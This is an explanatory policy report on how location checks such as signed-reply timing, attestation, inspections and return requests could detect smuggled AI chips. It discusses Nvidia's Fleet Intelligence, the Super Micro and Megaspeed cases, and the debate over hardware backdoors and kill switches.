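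Alpay and Alpay tested how much the number and position of the landmarks matter, using GPUs rented from cloud companies. In one test they used delays to 30 landmarks, and the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. Of the 11 false locations they then tried, the delays excluded nine, including Singapore and New York, but Reykjavik remained possible for a machine that its provider said was in Sofia.

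RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes at published positions, gave much better results. With 168 usable probes, the estimated position of a Blackwell B200 was within 44 km of its declared data center, and the measurements excluded all 11 false locations. The nearest probe received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by the fiber formula puts the chip at most 79 km away. An older V100 chip had almost as many usable probes, 167, but the nearest useful one gave a limit of 298 km, and the estimate was 270 km from the declared site. A few probes close to the chip evidently improve the estimate more than many distant ones.

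These machines belonged to companies with no reason to cheat, and the companies themselves declared the "true" positions. Still, other research on honest networks gives similar figures. The interview-based memo cites a 2022 study that had a median error under 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, and *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) reports locations within 100 km over much of the area its system covers, mainly in the United States.

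A timing check accurate to within 100 km can distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Johor from Singapore, across a narrow strait, or one Johor data center from another. Timing alone would therefore miss many of the short moves that the Chip Security Act would make exporters report. It would also be unreliable near borders with restricted countries. IAPS gives the example of Gdansk in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad.

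The number of landmarks needed depends on what the check has to show. IAPS expected that several dozen at most would be enough to show only that chips are outside restricted countries. A few would cover each distant region, such as South America or Australia, while East Asia and Eastern Europe would need roughly one for each major city. Transformer quotes a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers, and AI Frontiers says that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide. The landmarks could be ordinary rented machines in existing data centers.

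### Proving which chip replied

Timing replies doesn't show where a chip is if another device can answer in its place. A smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Johor to reply to the landmarks while the chip itself went to Shenzhen. Attestation, a chip's proof of its identity, is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip and issues a certificate containing a matching public key. Only that chip can sign a reply with its secret key, and anyone with the certificate can check the signature.

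The challenge has to be random for the same reason. If the server sent the same number every time, the owner could record the chip's signed reply and play it back from Johor indefinitely.

Signatures also defeat the simplest kind of relay. The computer in Johor could pass each challenge on to Shenzhen and wait for the chip to sign it, but the trip to Shenzhen and back would delay the reply. A relay can help a smuggler only if it uses a faster line than the server expects or holds the chip's key.

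GPUs generally can't run the whole exchange themselves. According to the interview-based memo, an ordinary processor (CPU) in the same machine would handle the messages and pass on what the GPU had signed. The CPU must not be able to copy the key or sign anything itself, because the server checking the location would then be timing the CPU, which could be in a different country from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay's test has a similar weakness. Its probes timed replies from a network port on the host machine, not from the GPU, so the result shows where the port was. Alpay and Alpay use other measurements to tie the GPU to the same record, but these don't prove that the GPU and the port were in the same building.

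Recent Nvidia data-center chips already have the keys as part of a feature called confidential computing, which lets customers check a rented machine before they trust it with private data. *Confidential Compute Attestation*, a guide from the cloud company io.net, shows customers how to verify that their H200s are genuine Nvidia hardware.

Experts disagree somewhat about how safe the keys are. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is on the chip, very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, reply that Nvidia did not design confidential computing to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. They think a well-equipped attacker could perhaps extract a key with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope, which are laboratory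 tools for examining and altering circuits. Since every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would need to repeat the work 10,000 times, unless the first extraction revealed an easier way. That would seriously hinder a small smuggling ring, though perhaps not a government.

Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead, since no two GPUs leave the factory exactly alike. In their test, the many small processors inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so differs from chip to chip. The server supplies a number that changes the conditions of the race, so the owner can't reuse an old result. In 480 runs on 24 H200s, the method identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and 100 percent of the time when it used the better of two runs.

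But 24 chips is a very small sample, and Tee and Happel say they don't yet know whether the fingerprints survive shipping, aging or changes in temperature. The test also takes about 2.9 seconds to run, which a server timing the reply has to subtract. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the distance would be off by about 2,900 km, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who found a way to run the test 1 percent faster could hide a move of the same size. For now, the built-in keys are more practical.

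A chip's key also makes the chip easier to locate than customers' data in the cloud, which much of this research first set out to find. GeoFINDR dismisses that effort as pointless because cloud companies routinely keep copies of the same data in several places. A key identifies a single chip as long as it stays inside that chip.

### The H100 prototype

By July 2025, a small team had combined an Nvidia H100's confidential computing feature with timed messages to estimate where the chip was, using only publicly available software. Their landmarks were servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial cloud service, according to Transformer. *The Chip Security Act* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2025) calls the team data center security experts, but they described themselves as "generalist software engineers" and said the work took a few weeks.

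Neither article names the builders or says how close the estimate came to the H100's real position. The Foundation gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 km) for timing methods in general, not for the prototype. That figure is close to the one from the European study, which did not involve AI chips.

The prototype is good evidence that the method can run on a chip already on sale, without new hardware. It gives little evidence of how the method would perform across thousands of data centers, or against an owner trying to fool it. Avellar and Grunewald call it a rudimentary version. Nvidia has since developed its own software on the same principle, timing communication between GPUs and servers that Nvidia runs. The software is now part of its Fleet Intelligence product.

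### Why not use GPS?

Satellite positioning is poorly suited to locating AI chips. A GPS receiver can be accurate to about 3 meters under open sky, but AI chips work inside metal racks in large buildings, where satellite signals are weak or absent. The chips also have no antenna, and designers have little room to add one.

A bigger problem is that GPS signals can be faked. A receiver calculates and reports its position using the signals that reach it, and a data center's owner can control those signals. Civilian GPS signals are not encrypted, and IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. In 2013 a University of Texas team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Location signals from mobile phone masts or Wi-Fi can be faked too. An internet address is even less reliable, because anyone can buy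 a service that makes a computer in China appear to be in Malaysia.

In the delay method, a trusted server makes the measurement instead, and the owner can only affect how quickly the reply arrives.

Authenticated satellite signals, which are much harder to forge, may help at some sites. Europe's Galileo system provides them for civilian use, and the interview-based memo suggests using them for data centers near a restricted border. The owner would have to install an outdoor antenna. Someone would also have to confirm that the chips were connected to the antenna and in the same building, because the signal would show only the antenna's location.

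### Chips that don't answer, and answers that mislead

A chip can reply only after someone has installed it, powered it and connected it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald accept that delay-based checks would not detect diversion during shipping or storage, which can last for months. Chips in air-gapped data centers couldn't reply either, and most other data centers have firewalls that would block the landmarks' messages until the owner changed the settings. The memo proposes making owners report when they resell a chip or take it out of service, so that a chip's failure to reply would count against its owner if there were no such report.

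A chip's owner can deliberately delay its replies. IAPS cites a 2010 study in which attackers shifted a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km and had a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. This matters much less for confirming that a chip is outside China than for finding a chip that could be anywhere. The server can refuse to clear any chip that takes longer than a set time to reply, so added delay would only draw attention to the chip.

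Landmarks are computers, so an attacker who took control of some of them could make them report false times. One study that IAPS cites found that an attacker with a third of the landmarks could shift the result by about 700 km. *BFT-PoLoc* presents a way of combining the measurements that tolerates some landmarks that report false times. Keeping landmarks out of countries whose governments might seize them would also help. This would reduce accuracy little where it matters, because the check only has to confirm that chips are in Malaysia, for example, and doesn't have to identify which Chinese city a missing chip has reached.

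Specialists differ on how soon delay-based checks could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the United States could introduce them in about a year, at a cost they consider low for chipmakers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but relatively imprecise, and estimates two to four years. The shorter estimate seems reasonable for a first system that catches careless smugglers, given how quickly the H100 prototype was built, but a system that had to withstand a determined government would take longer.

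### Inspections, cameras and return requests

Inspectors can also visit the data center. Beforehand, the data center would send BIS or an accredited auditor its export license, a map of its racks and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors would then choose chips at random, check their serial numbers against the list and photograph what they found. A visit can be useful even without the list. For example, inspectors could find that a building has room for only a few hundred GPUs when the company has imported thousands.

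Inspectors can be fooled too. US prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case filled a site with non-working replica servers and put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on them. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check people's credentials and test that the machines work. The strongest test is to turn on a chip and have it produce a signature, which a non-working replica can't do.

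Checking by video is cheaper than sending inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency already keeps cameras in tamper-evident cases at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. In a data center, fixed cameras could each film at least one other camera, so that anyone who tampered with one would appear in another's footage. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gave directions, such as to open a certain rack or hold up a code the auditor had just made up. Such requests make it hard to pass off a recording as live video, though software that generates fake video in real time may eventually make it possible to fake the responses.

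Under a random return request, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or commercial office, where staff would check that each chip was genuine and send it back. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would be a small burden. At one American supercomputing center with 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. BIS could also lend the owner a spare. However, Avellar and Grunewald don't show that a chip can be removed as easily from a 72-GPU Grace Blackwell system.

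The 48-hour deadline may be too generous. Shenzhen is only a few hours from Singapore by air, so a smuggler could probably get one chip back in time. It would be much harder to pull dozens of chips out of a working data center in China and get them all through customs by the deadline, so return requests would work better in batches.

The ratings in the table are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgments. No export-control agency has results that could be used to check the ratings for the two new methods, timing and return requests.

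| Method | Rated effectiveness | Access to the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | High | None | No information until the chip is online |
| On-site inspection | High | Full visit | Expensive; staff can stage equipment |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Visit to install them | Fake or altered video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Staff with a camera | Fake or altered video |
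| Random return request | High | Removal of selected chips | Needs a registry; owner may fetch the chip from abroad |
| Export documents | Low | None | Forged papers and shell companies |

### How many chips would inspectors need to check?

Inspectors don't have to find every chip to learn whether many are missing. If a share *p* of the chips is missing and inspectors check *n* chips at random, the chance that they find at least one missing is

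1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1 percent of the chips are missing, each check has a 99 percent chance of finding its chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks do so is 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5 percent, so 300 checks have about a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip. With 100 checks, the chance is 63 percent.

A sample of 300 works about as well for a million chips as for 10,000, which makes sampling attractive for an agency as small as BIS. But 1 percent of a million chips is 10,000, as many as in the largest single shipments Grunewald describes. If there were 5 million chips, BIS would need about 1,500 checks to have the same 95 percent chance of noticing that 10,000 of them, or 0.2 percent, were missing.

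| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |

The formula assumes that every chip is equally likely to be picked, which requires a full registry. BIS doesn't have one, and chips that a reseller never registered would never be picked. Inspectors also can't save on travel by checking 300 chips in one building, because they would learn only about that building. Smuggled chips tend to disappear together, through one shell company, so the sample needs to cover many owners.

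It also assumes that a check always exposes a missing chip. If good replicas fooled the inspectors half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks would fall from 95 to 78 percent. Checks could also raise false alarms, because at the supercomputing center's replacement rate, one or two chips in any 300 would fail within a year and be removed from their racks. An owner would need records of those replacements, and BIS would need a way to confirm them.

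Avellar and Grunewald suggest using the methods in layers, with timing as the routine check and inspections for whatever looks suspicious. Far fewer inspections are then needed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, and 9,500 chips give a signed reply fast enough to clear them. If the timing checks are sound, all 100 missing chips are among the remaining 500. Since one in five of those is missing, checking 14 at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding a missing one. Without the timing checks, it would take about 300 random checks.

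## Would location checks catch smugglers?

Location checks would probably catch careless smugglers and make it harder to divert chips repeatedly through the same company. They would be less effective against smugglers who send machines to China still in their boxes, and would not stop Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence system could carry out such checks, but the parts Nvidia has documented rely heavily on what a chip's owner reports.

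### What Fleet Intelligence reads

Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence to help data center operators look after their GPUs. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent reads each GPU's power use, temperature, utilization and errors, along with data about the rest of the server and its network connections. It sends the readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, which shows them to the operator on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* (2026), the agent can't change the server's settings. Its source code is public, so operators can check what it collects.

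The agent also runs an integrity check every day, which is a form of attestation:

1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The GPU signs the measurements with a key stored on the chip.
3. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's attestation service.
4. The service compares them with the values Nvidia expects and returns a pass or a fail.

This check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor a Hopper chip but can't attest it, even though Hopper chips have signing keys and the H100 prototype used them. So the readings from an H100 or H200 are unsigned and come from a machine the owner controls. A dishonest owner could presumably alter the agent to report chips that are no longer there.

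Passing the daily integrity check shows that a Blackwell chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its firmware, but not where the chip is. The dashboard sorts machines into "compute zones", which Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes as groups of machines in similar locations, such as data centers, states or countries. The operator chooses the zone. In the newer version, according to Nvidia's *Inventory* page, the operator gives the zone's name to the agent during enrollment, and a machine without one appears as "Unassigned". Nvidia's *Usage* page says the label is optional and the operator can overwrite it later. A company could therefore move a Blackwell server from Johor to Shenzhen, leave its label as "Johor", and keep passing the check as long as the agent could reach Nvidia's service.

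Timing the replies could expose that move. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* cites a December 2025 Reuters report that Nvidia's timing feature can indicate which country a chip is running in. Nvidia's technical post of May 2026 explains attestation in some detail but doesn't mention timing. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. It is therefore unclear how many enrolled GPUs Nvidia could locate without relying on the owner's word.

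### From an option to a requirement

Nvidia first described the service in December 2025, in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, as optional for customers to install. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged that an opt-in tool was unlikely to work against smuggling because operators could decline it. The objection was fair, and Nvidia has since answered part of it.

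In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enroll to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. Everyone else could still decline, and Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would have to join.

On 30 November, the day before Huang's closed-door interview with House members, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It said the tool lets customers "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*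 (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nvidia's announcement left out most of the details needed to enforce the requirement. Nvidia didn't give a starting date or explain how it would confirm a GPU's location during an audit (TecnoAndroid, 2026). It also hasn't disclosed any penalty for companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*. An operator can stop the agent or remove a machine from the service with a single command. Operators need that command to retire old machines, but Nvidia would have to decide how long a machine can go without reporting before someone asks where it is.

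Nvidia's strongest penalty is probably to stop supplying a customer. That gives a neocloud that wants next year's chips a good reason to comply, but not a shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment. The requirement doesn't cover buyers that aren't neoclouds.

Some of Nvidia's customers are willing to use the tool. Richard Rudometkin is a vice president at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia servers and has a hub in Malaysia. He told CRN that if promising to use the tool would help customers get approved, "by all means, we're going to do it" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The first companies to enroll may therefore be those least likely to be smuggling chips.

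### How much of the world's stock is enrolled?

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. That is fewer than half the number in xAI's first Colossus data center. Nvidia gives no total to compare it with, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate allows a rough calculation. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power, the whole is about

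660,000 ÷ 0.03 = 22 million H100-equivalents.

The enrolled GPUs would make up less than half of one percent of that total if they were all H100s, and about 1 percent if they were all Blackwells, which are a little over twice as fast. The comparison is imprecise because Epoch AI's figure is for the end of 2025 and the world total includes other companies' chips.

The share of foreign neoclouds' GPUs matters more for smuggling, but nobody outside Nvidia can calculate it from these figures because Nvidia hasn't said where the 100,000 GPUs are. Lambda, one of the early users Nvidia names, is an American company that the new requirement doesn't cover.

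### The Super Micro case

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, including an executive and another senior employee, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that an intermediary company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say the servers traveled from the United States through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, then on to China in unmarked boxes. About $510 million of equipment allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports these figures and notes that no court has found the men guilty.

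If the allegations are true, a location check would not have helped while the servers were in transit, because boxed servers can't respond to a ping.

A location check would have helped a great deal at the inspection, because the non-working replicas the defendants allegedly displayed couldn't have signed a reply. The inspector would have needed to know only that the servers weren't responding from where they were supposed to be, not that they were in China.

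A required system might also have raised suspicion before anyone visited. The intermediary would have bought a very large number of servers and enrolled few of them, and Nvidia could have asked why. But the intermediary could have answered that the servers were still in their boxes. Prosecutors say the $510 million of equipment left within a few weeks, so if Nvidia had given every buyer 60 days to install and enroll a server, all of it would have been in China before the deadline. The missed deadline would have alerted Nvidia in time to stop later orders, but not that one.

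The servers' new owners would have been unlikely to install the agent or let it contact Nvidia. So the system would have shown that the servers were missing, but investigators would still have had to find out where they went.

The case is also relevant to who should run the checks. If Super Micro had run them itself, the warnings could have gone to colleagues of the accused, or to the accused themselves. Checks run by Nvidia or BIS would have avoided this problem.

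### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a harder case for location checks. The Singapore cloud company's imports make up a large part of Epoch AI's database of alleged smuggling, and the non-profit C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. US and Singaporean authorities have been investigating it for more than a year over suspected diversion. The company denies wrongdoing, and Huang told the Senate on 3 December that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China.

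A few weeks before the Senate hearing, Huang called Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed "completely normal" and said, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one", Tom's Hardware reported. At the hearing, he said Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's efforts to inspect its shipments. Nvidia "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes," he said, according to The Korea Times. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

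The two statements may both be true. A "deployment" would normally mean installed GPUs, so Nvidia could have counted all of those without knowing what was in the unopened boxes. That would also fit the gap Epoch AI recorded between the chips Megaspeed imported and those Nvidia could count at its sites. But the gap doesn't prove smuggling, because some of the missing chips may have been in storage.

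Fleet Intelligence would have counted the installed GPUs more cheaply than visits did, and it would have shown if any of them later stopped reporting. It could not have checked the machines still in boxes, which were the ones in dispute. Someone needed to open the boxes, plug in a sample of the machines and see whether they could sign a reply. A random return request would have served the same purpose. Megaspeed could have refused that too, but a refusal would have been informative. Nvidia stopped selling to the company because of blocked inspections, without proof of smuggling.

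Megaspeed's situation also shows that a missing signal can have an innocent cause. In April, the landlord of its data center in Malaysia ended its contract and gave another customer its 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power tens of thousands of GPUs. If Megaspeed had filled the data center, all of those GPUs would have stopped sending signals when the company moved out and stayed offline while they were in trucks and warehouses. A location check can confirm that they arrived at the new site, but someone has to track them in between.

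A more recent case is better suited to location checks. Bloomberg found Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data center reportedly linked to Alice Huang, a former top executive at Megaspeed. The server maker Gigabyte confirmed that they first went to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte didn't name the customer, and its statement doesn't establish who moved the servers or whether the customer knew. But Blackwell chips can attest, and the seller knew which country they were supposed to be in. If the customer had been required to enroll the servers, they would either never have checked in from Malaysia or have checked in there and then stopped. Nvidia could then have investigated without waiting for reporters to find the servers.

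### Renting chips that never move

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle a GPU if it can rent one over the internet. The GPU never leaves the data center, so a location check would find nothing wrong. Fleet Intelligence would show how busy the GPU was, but the readings Nvidia describes don't include the customer's name.

BIS tried to close this route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The agency, as quoted by Martin, wanted to stop companies from getting around its restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule works mainly through the sale of chips, since the exporter needs the license. The license requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil adds a second control, since BIS can now ask who the tenants will be before it approves a shipment there.

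Nvidia responded by stopping shipments to all of those countries except Brazil, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*. It has also warned neoclouds to keep their Chinese clients to 49 percent. That advice wouldn't keep a large data center within the rule. If the limit applies to the number of GPUs, a neocloud with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the rule's threshold of about 750.

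The rule has a weaker legal basis than the controls on shipping chips. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department authority to regulate the renting itself. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has stalled in the Senate. Nvidia now says it supports legislation that would authorize the new rules.

Checking who rents a chip takes different evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters check their customers' ownership more closely before a sale, using corporate records to find links to restricted companies. They rate this as moderately effective, but it can't show who will rent from a neocloud a year later. To track renters, they propose audits of how much computing power each cloud company provides to each customer. They also rate these audits as moderately effective, but no export-control agency carries them out yet. An auditor would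 also have to recognize a Chinese company that rents through a subsidiary or front company in another country.

Smuggling chips and renting them abroad are partly substitutes. If location checks made smuggling more expensive, some Chinese developers would presumably rent more, and if the November rule made renting harder, smuggled chips would become more valuable. But some buyers can't easily switch to renting. A Chinese military laboratory, for instance, would have good reason not to run its work in a foreign data center. Location checks may therefore matter more for the users who worry Washington most than one would guess from the total number of smuggled chips.

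### Detection and deterrence

Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can be worth having even if smugglers can evade it, as long as it makes evasion more costly. The added cost depends on what happens after the check finds something. Fleet Intelligence can't switch off a smuggled chip, and American officials can't retrieve one from a data center in Shenzhen, so the benefit has to come from preventing later shipments.

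Suppose that each shipment has the same chance *q* of being noticed, and that sellers stop supplying a smuggler's company once they notice a diversion. The average number of shipments the company can make, including the one that gets it caught, is

1 ÷ *q*

If each shipment has a 5 percent chance of being noticed, a smuggler's company lasts for 20 shipments on average. If location checks raised the chance to 50 percent, it would last for two. The smuggler would then need a new company, site and cover story every two shipments on average, and would risk a fine or prosecution more often. That would deter some people and raise prices for buyers in China.

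Location checks wouldn't stop a determined buyer. Grunewald's largest shipments contain 10,000 GPUs, so two would still total 20,000 chips. A smuggler who expected to lose the company quickly would also have reason to make each shipment as large as possible, and the Super Micro allegations suggest that a lot of equipment can leave in a few weeks. Sellers could limit the damage by keeping a new customer's first order small and shipping the next one only after checks placed the first batch at the declared site.

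The calculation also assumes that the sellers stop. With Fleet Intelligence, the operator sees the data first, and the operator may be the smuggler. An operator can download an inventory report and show it to a BIS auditor, but a smuggler wouldn't volunteer a report that shows 5,000 GPUs missing. An alert is useful only if it reaches Nvidia or BIS without passing through the owner.

Nvidia is in the best position to act quickly because it can refuse the next order the same day, but it loses a sale each time it does. It has also been unclear who at Nvidia is responsible for export compliance. Lawmakers said that Huang described Teter as the person in charge, while Teter told them that he wasn't. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would appoint a chief compliance officer. This should settle the question, since the officer will report to both Huang and the board. Nvidia was still looking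 to fill the job at the time of the announcement.

The Chip Security Act would reduce reliance on Nvidia's judgment by requiring exporters to tell BIS about credible signs of diversion. The agency could then investigate or refer the case to the Justice Department, though it would need help from foreign governments. Malaysia may be willing to cooperate. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies in Malaysia buy its GPUs so that the government can help prevent unauthorized re-exports.

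BIS would have to distinguish alerts caused by smuggling from those caused by broken servers, late installations and changes of address. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They want BIS to accredit private auditors who could follow up alerts on its behalf, but no such accreditation system exists yet.

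## Does location verification put a backdoor in the chip?

A backdoor is a hidden or reserved way into a device that bypasses its owner's control. A location check that times a chip's signed reply does not require one, but it does rely on software, secret keys and servers, any of which an attacker could target. The industry's security objection is therefore partly right about location checks, though it is much stronger against kill switches, which some supporters of chip tracking also want.

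### The security objection

Nvidia's August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, is the best-known statement of the objection. Nvidia argued that a kill switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw that owners couldn't remove. Anyone who learned to operate it, whether a criminal or a foreign intelligence service, could use it on every chip of that design. Engineers try to avoid such single points of failure by layering safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. Companies and governments hurried to fix the Spectre and Meltdown flaws when researchers discovered them in ordinary processors, whereas in Nvidia's view a law requiring kill switches would order companies to create a flaw.

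The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law applies the same reasoning to location checks. Companies sell the same chips at home and abroad, so a mechanism meant to catch smugglers in Malaysia would also be in American hospitals, power grids and military systems. An attacker who found one weakness in it could learn where those machines are, or perhaps break in and disrupt them. Older chips might keep the weakness for years after it was fixed in newer ones, and security teams already struggle to protect equipment that manufacturers no longer support. CSIS reports that critics of the bill have a similar worry that a chip "calling home" gives spies and saboteurs something new to attack.

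Both Nvidia and the Center cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993. It encrypted phone calls and data but gave the government a way to obtain the decryption keys. Officials said it was secure, but the next year a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the part of the design that provided government access. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

This objection doesn't depend on the US government abusing its access. Even an honest agency can't guarantee that a mechanism has no bugs, and a bug is more useful to an attacker when more chips share the mechanism.

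In its post, Nvidia argues against kill switches and secret access but never mentions location checks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes the post as a response to a lawmaker's proposal for both location checks and limits on starting up a chip, which matches Bill Foster's plan of May 2025. Nvidia's objections could apply to the startup limits without applying to the location checks.

### Locating, monitoring, disabling and reading

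The debate involves four functions, which people often treat as one. They require different things from the chip and would do different amounts of harm if misused.

| Function | What an outsider could learn or do | What it requires | Does a timed, signed reply need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Learn roughly where the chip is | A key in the chip, a program to pass on messages, trusted servers | Yes |
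| Monitoring | See power use, temperature and how busy the chip is | A program that reads the chip's sensors and counters | No |
| Disabling | Stop the chip or slow it down | Firmware or hardware that obeys a remote command, or stops without a valid license | No |
| Reading | See the customer's models and data | Access to the chip's memory or to the customer's encryption keys | No |

In a timing check, the server sends the chip a random number, not an instruction, and the chip returns a signature that contains nothing about the chip's work. Transformer likewise concludes that these checks need neither a kill switch nor a backdoor.

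The difference matters most when a server is attacked or fails. An attacker who took over every landmark server could make chips look as if they had moved when they hadn't. Companies and BIS would waste time investigating, but the chips would keep running. If the chips instead needed a license from a central server, an attacker who controlled that server could stop them all by refusing to renew it. A power failure at the server could also stop them, unless the designers had allowed for one. The Center's warning about a risk to human life applies to the licensing system.

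A signed reply still reveals which chip sent it, that the chip is online, and what network address it uses. If 10,000 chips at one site replied every day, whoever ran the landmarks could see the size of the data center and track its growth, which would be useful to a competitor.

Monitoring reveals more than a chip's location. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software reads power use and utilization. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, points out that patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training a model. Fleet Intelligence combines two of the functions in the table, so a government that wanted only locations could ask for a much simpler program.

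### How supporters answer

The Action Fund argues that a software update could add the timing check to existing chips, using the secure channels they already use to prove their identity. The program would run separately from the customer's work and could not slow the chip down or see its data. It would locate a chip to within about 50 miles. Companies would hold the results and contact the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

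It also rejects the comparison with Clipper. Clipper was built to let the government read private messages, and it used special hardware and secret algorithms. A location check has a different purpose, and its designers could publish everything except the keys. These are good reasons to expect less harm, but the comparison still partly holds. Clipper also failed because its designers had missed a flaw, and publishing a design makes flaws easier to find but doesn't guarantee that someone will find them.

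The Action Fund then says that even Nvidia accepts that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". The quotation omits the word "optional", which comes just before "software features" in Nvidia's post. Nvidia was defending functions such as "find my phone", which owners can choose to turn on, whereas a check required by law is not optional.

Nvidia weakened its distinction between voluntary and compulsory reporting in November 2026, when it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to report their chips' locations through Fleet Intelligence. A company can refuse a supplier's terms more easily than it can refuse the law, but the difference may be small for a neocloud that depends on Nvidia's chips. The requirement makes it hard for Nvidia to argue that compulsory reporting is in itself a backdoor.

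The promise that the owner would control the software is a harder problem for supporters, because the owner may be a smuggler, who would switch the check off. But a check that the owner can't switch off starts to resemble the control "beyond user control" that Nvidia objects to.

The timing check largely avoids this dilemma because it doesn't need to run against the owner's will. An owner could inspect the program. They could also block its messages or delete it, but then the chip would fail to reply, and someone could ask where it was. The only part that must be out of the owner's reach is the signing key, which Nvidia already puts in its recent data-center chips. But this design depends on the government following up on missing replies, and officials who tire of doing so may ask for a program that owners can't remove.

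Some owners may not need the software. CBO (2026), the office that estimates the cost of bills for Congress, lists on-site audits and legal attestations alongside location trackers as ways to meet the House bill's requirements. A foreign hospital or defense contractor that didn't want an outside connection could ask for inspections instead, though Commerce would decide whether to accept them. In June 2026 Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which contains that version, would let Commerce set different requirements by region and by company.

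### What an attacker could still reach

The program that handles the messages runs on the GPU's server. It needs no access to customers' data, but if it is badly written, an attacker can use it to break into the server and may then reach things the program never used. This is the most realistic version of the Center's warning. Companies can reduce the risk by giving the program very few permissions and publishing its source code, as Nvidia has done for the Fleet Intelligence agent.

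The outside connection is another weak point. Lava found the banned B300 chips on China Telecom's network because their monitoring software was reachable from the internet. Lava was looking for smuggled chips, but a hostile agency could search for American or Japanese ones in the same way. It would be safer for the data center's machine to open the connection to the landmark, so that its firewall could keep blocking unsolicited traffic.

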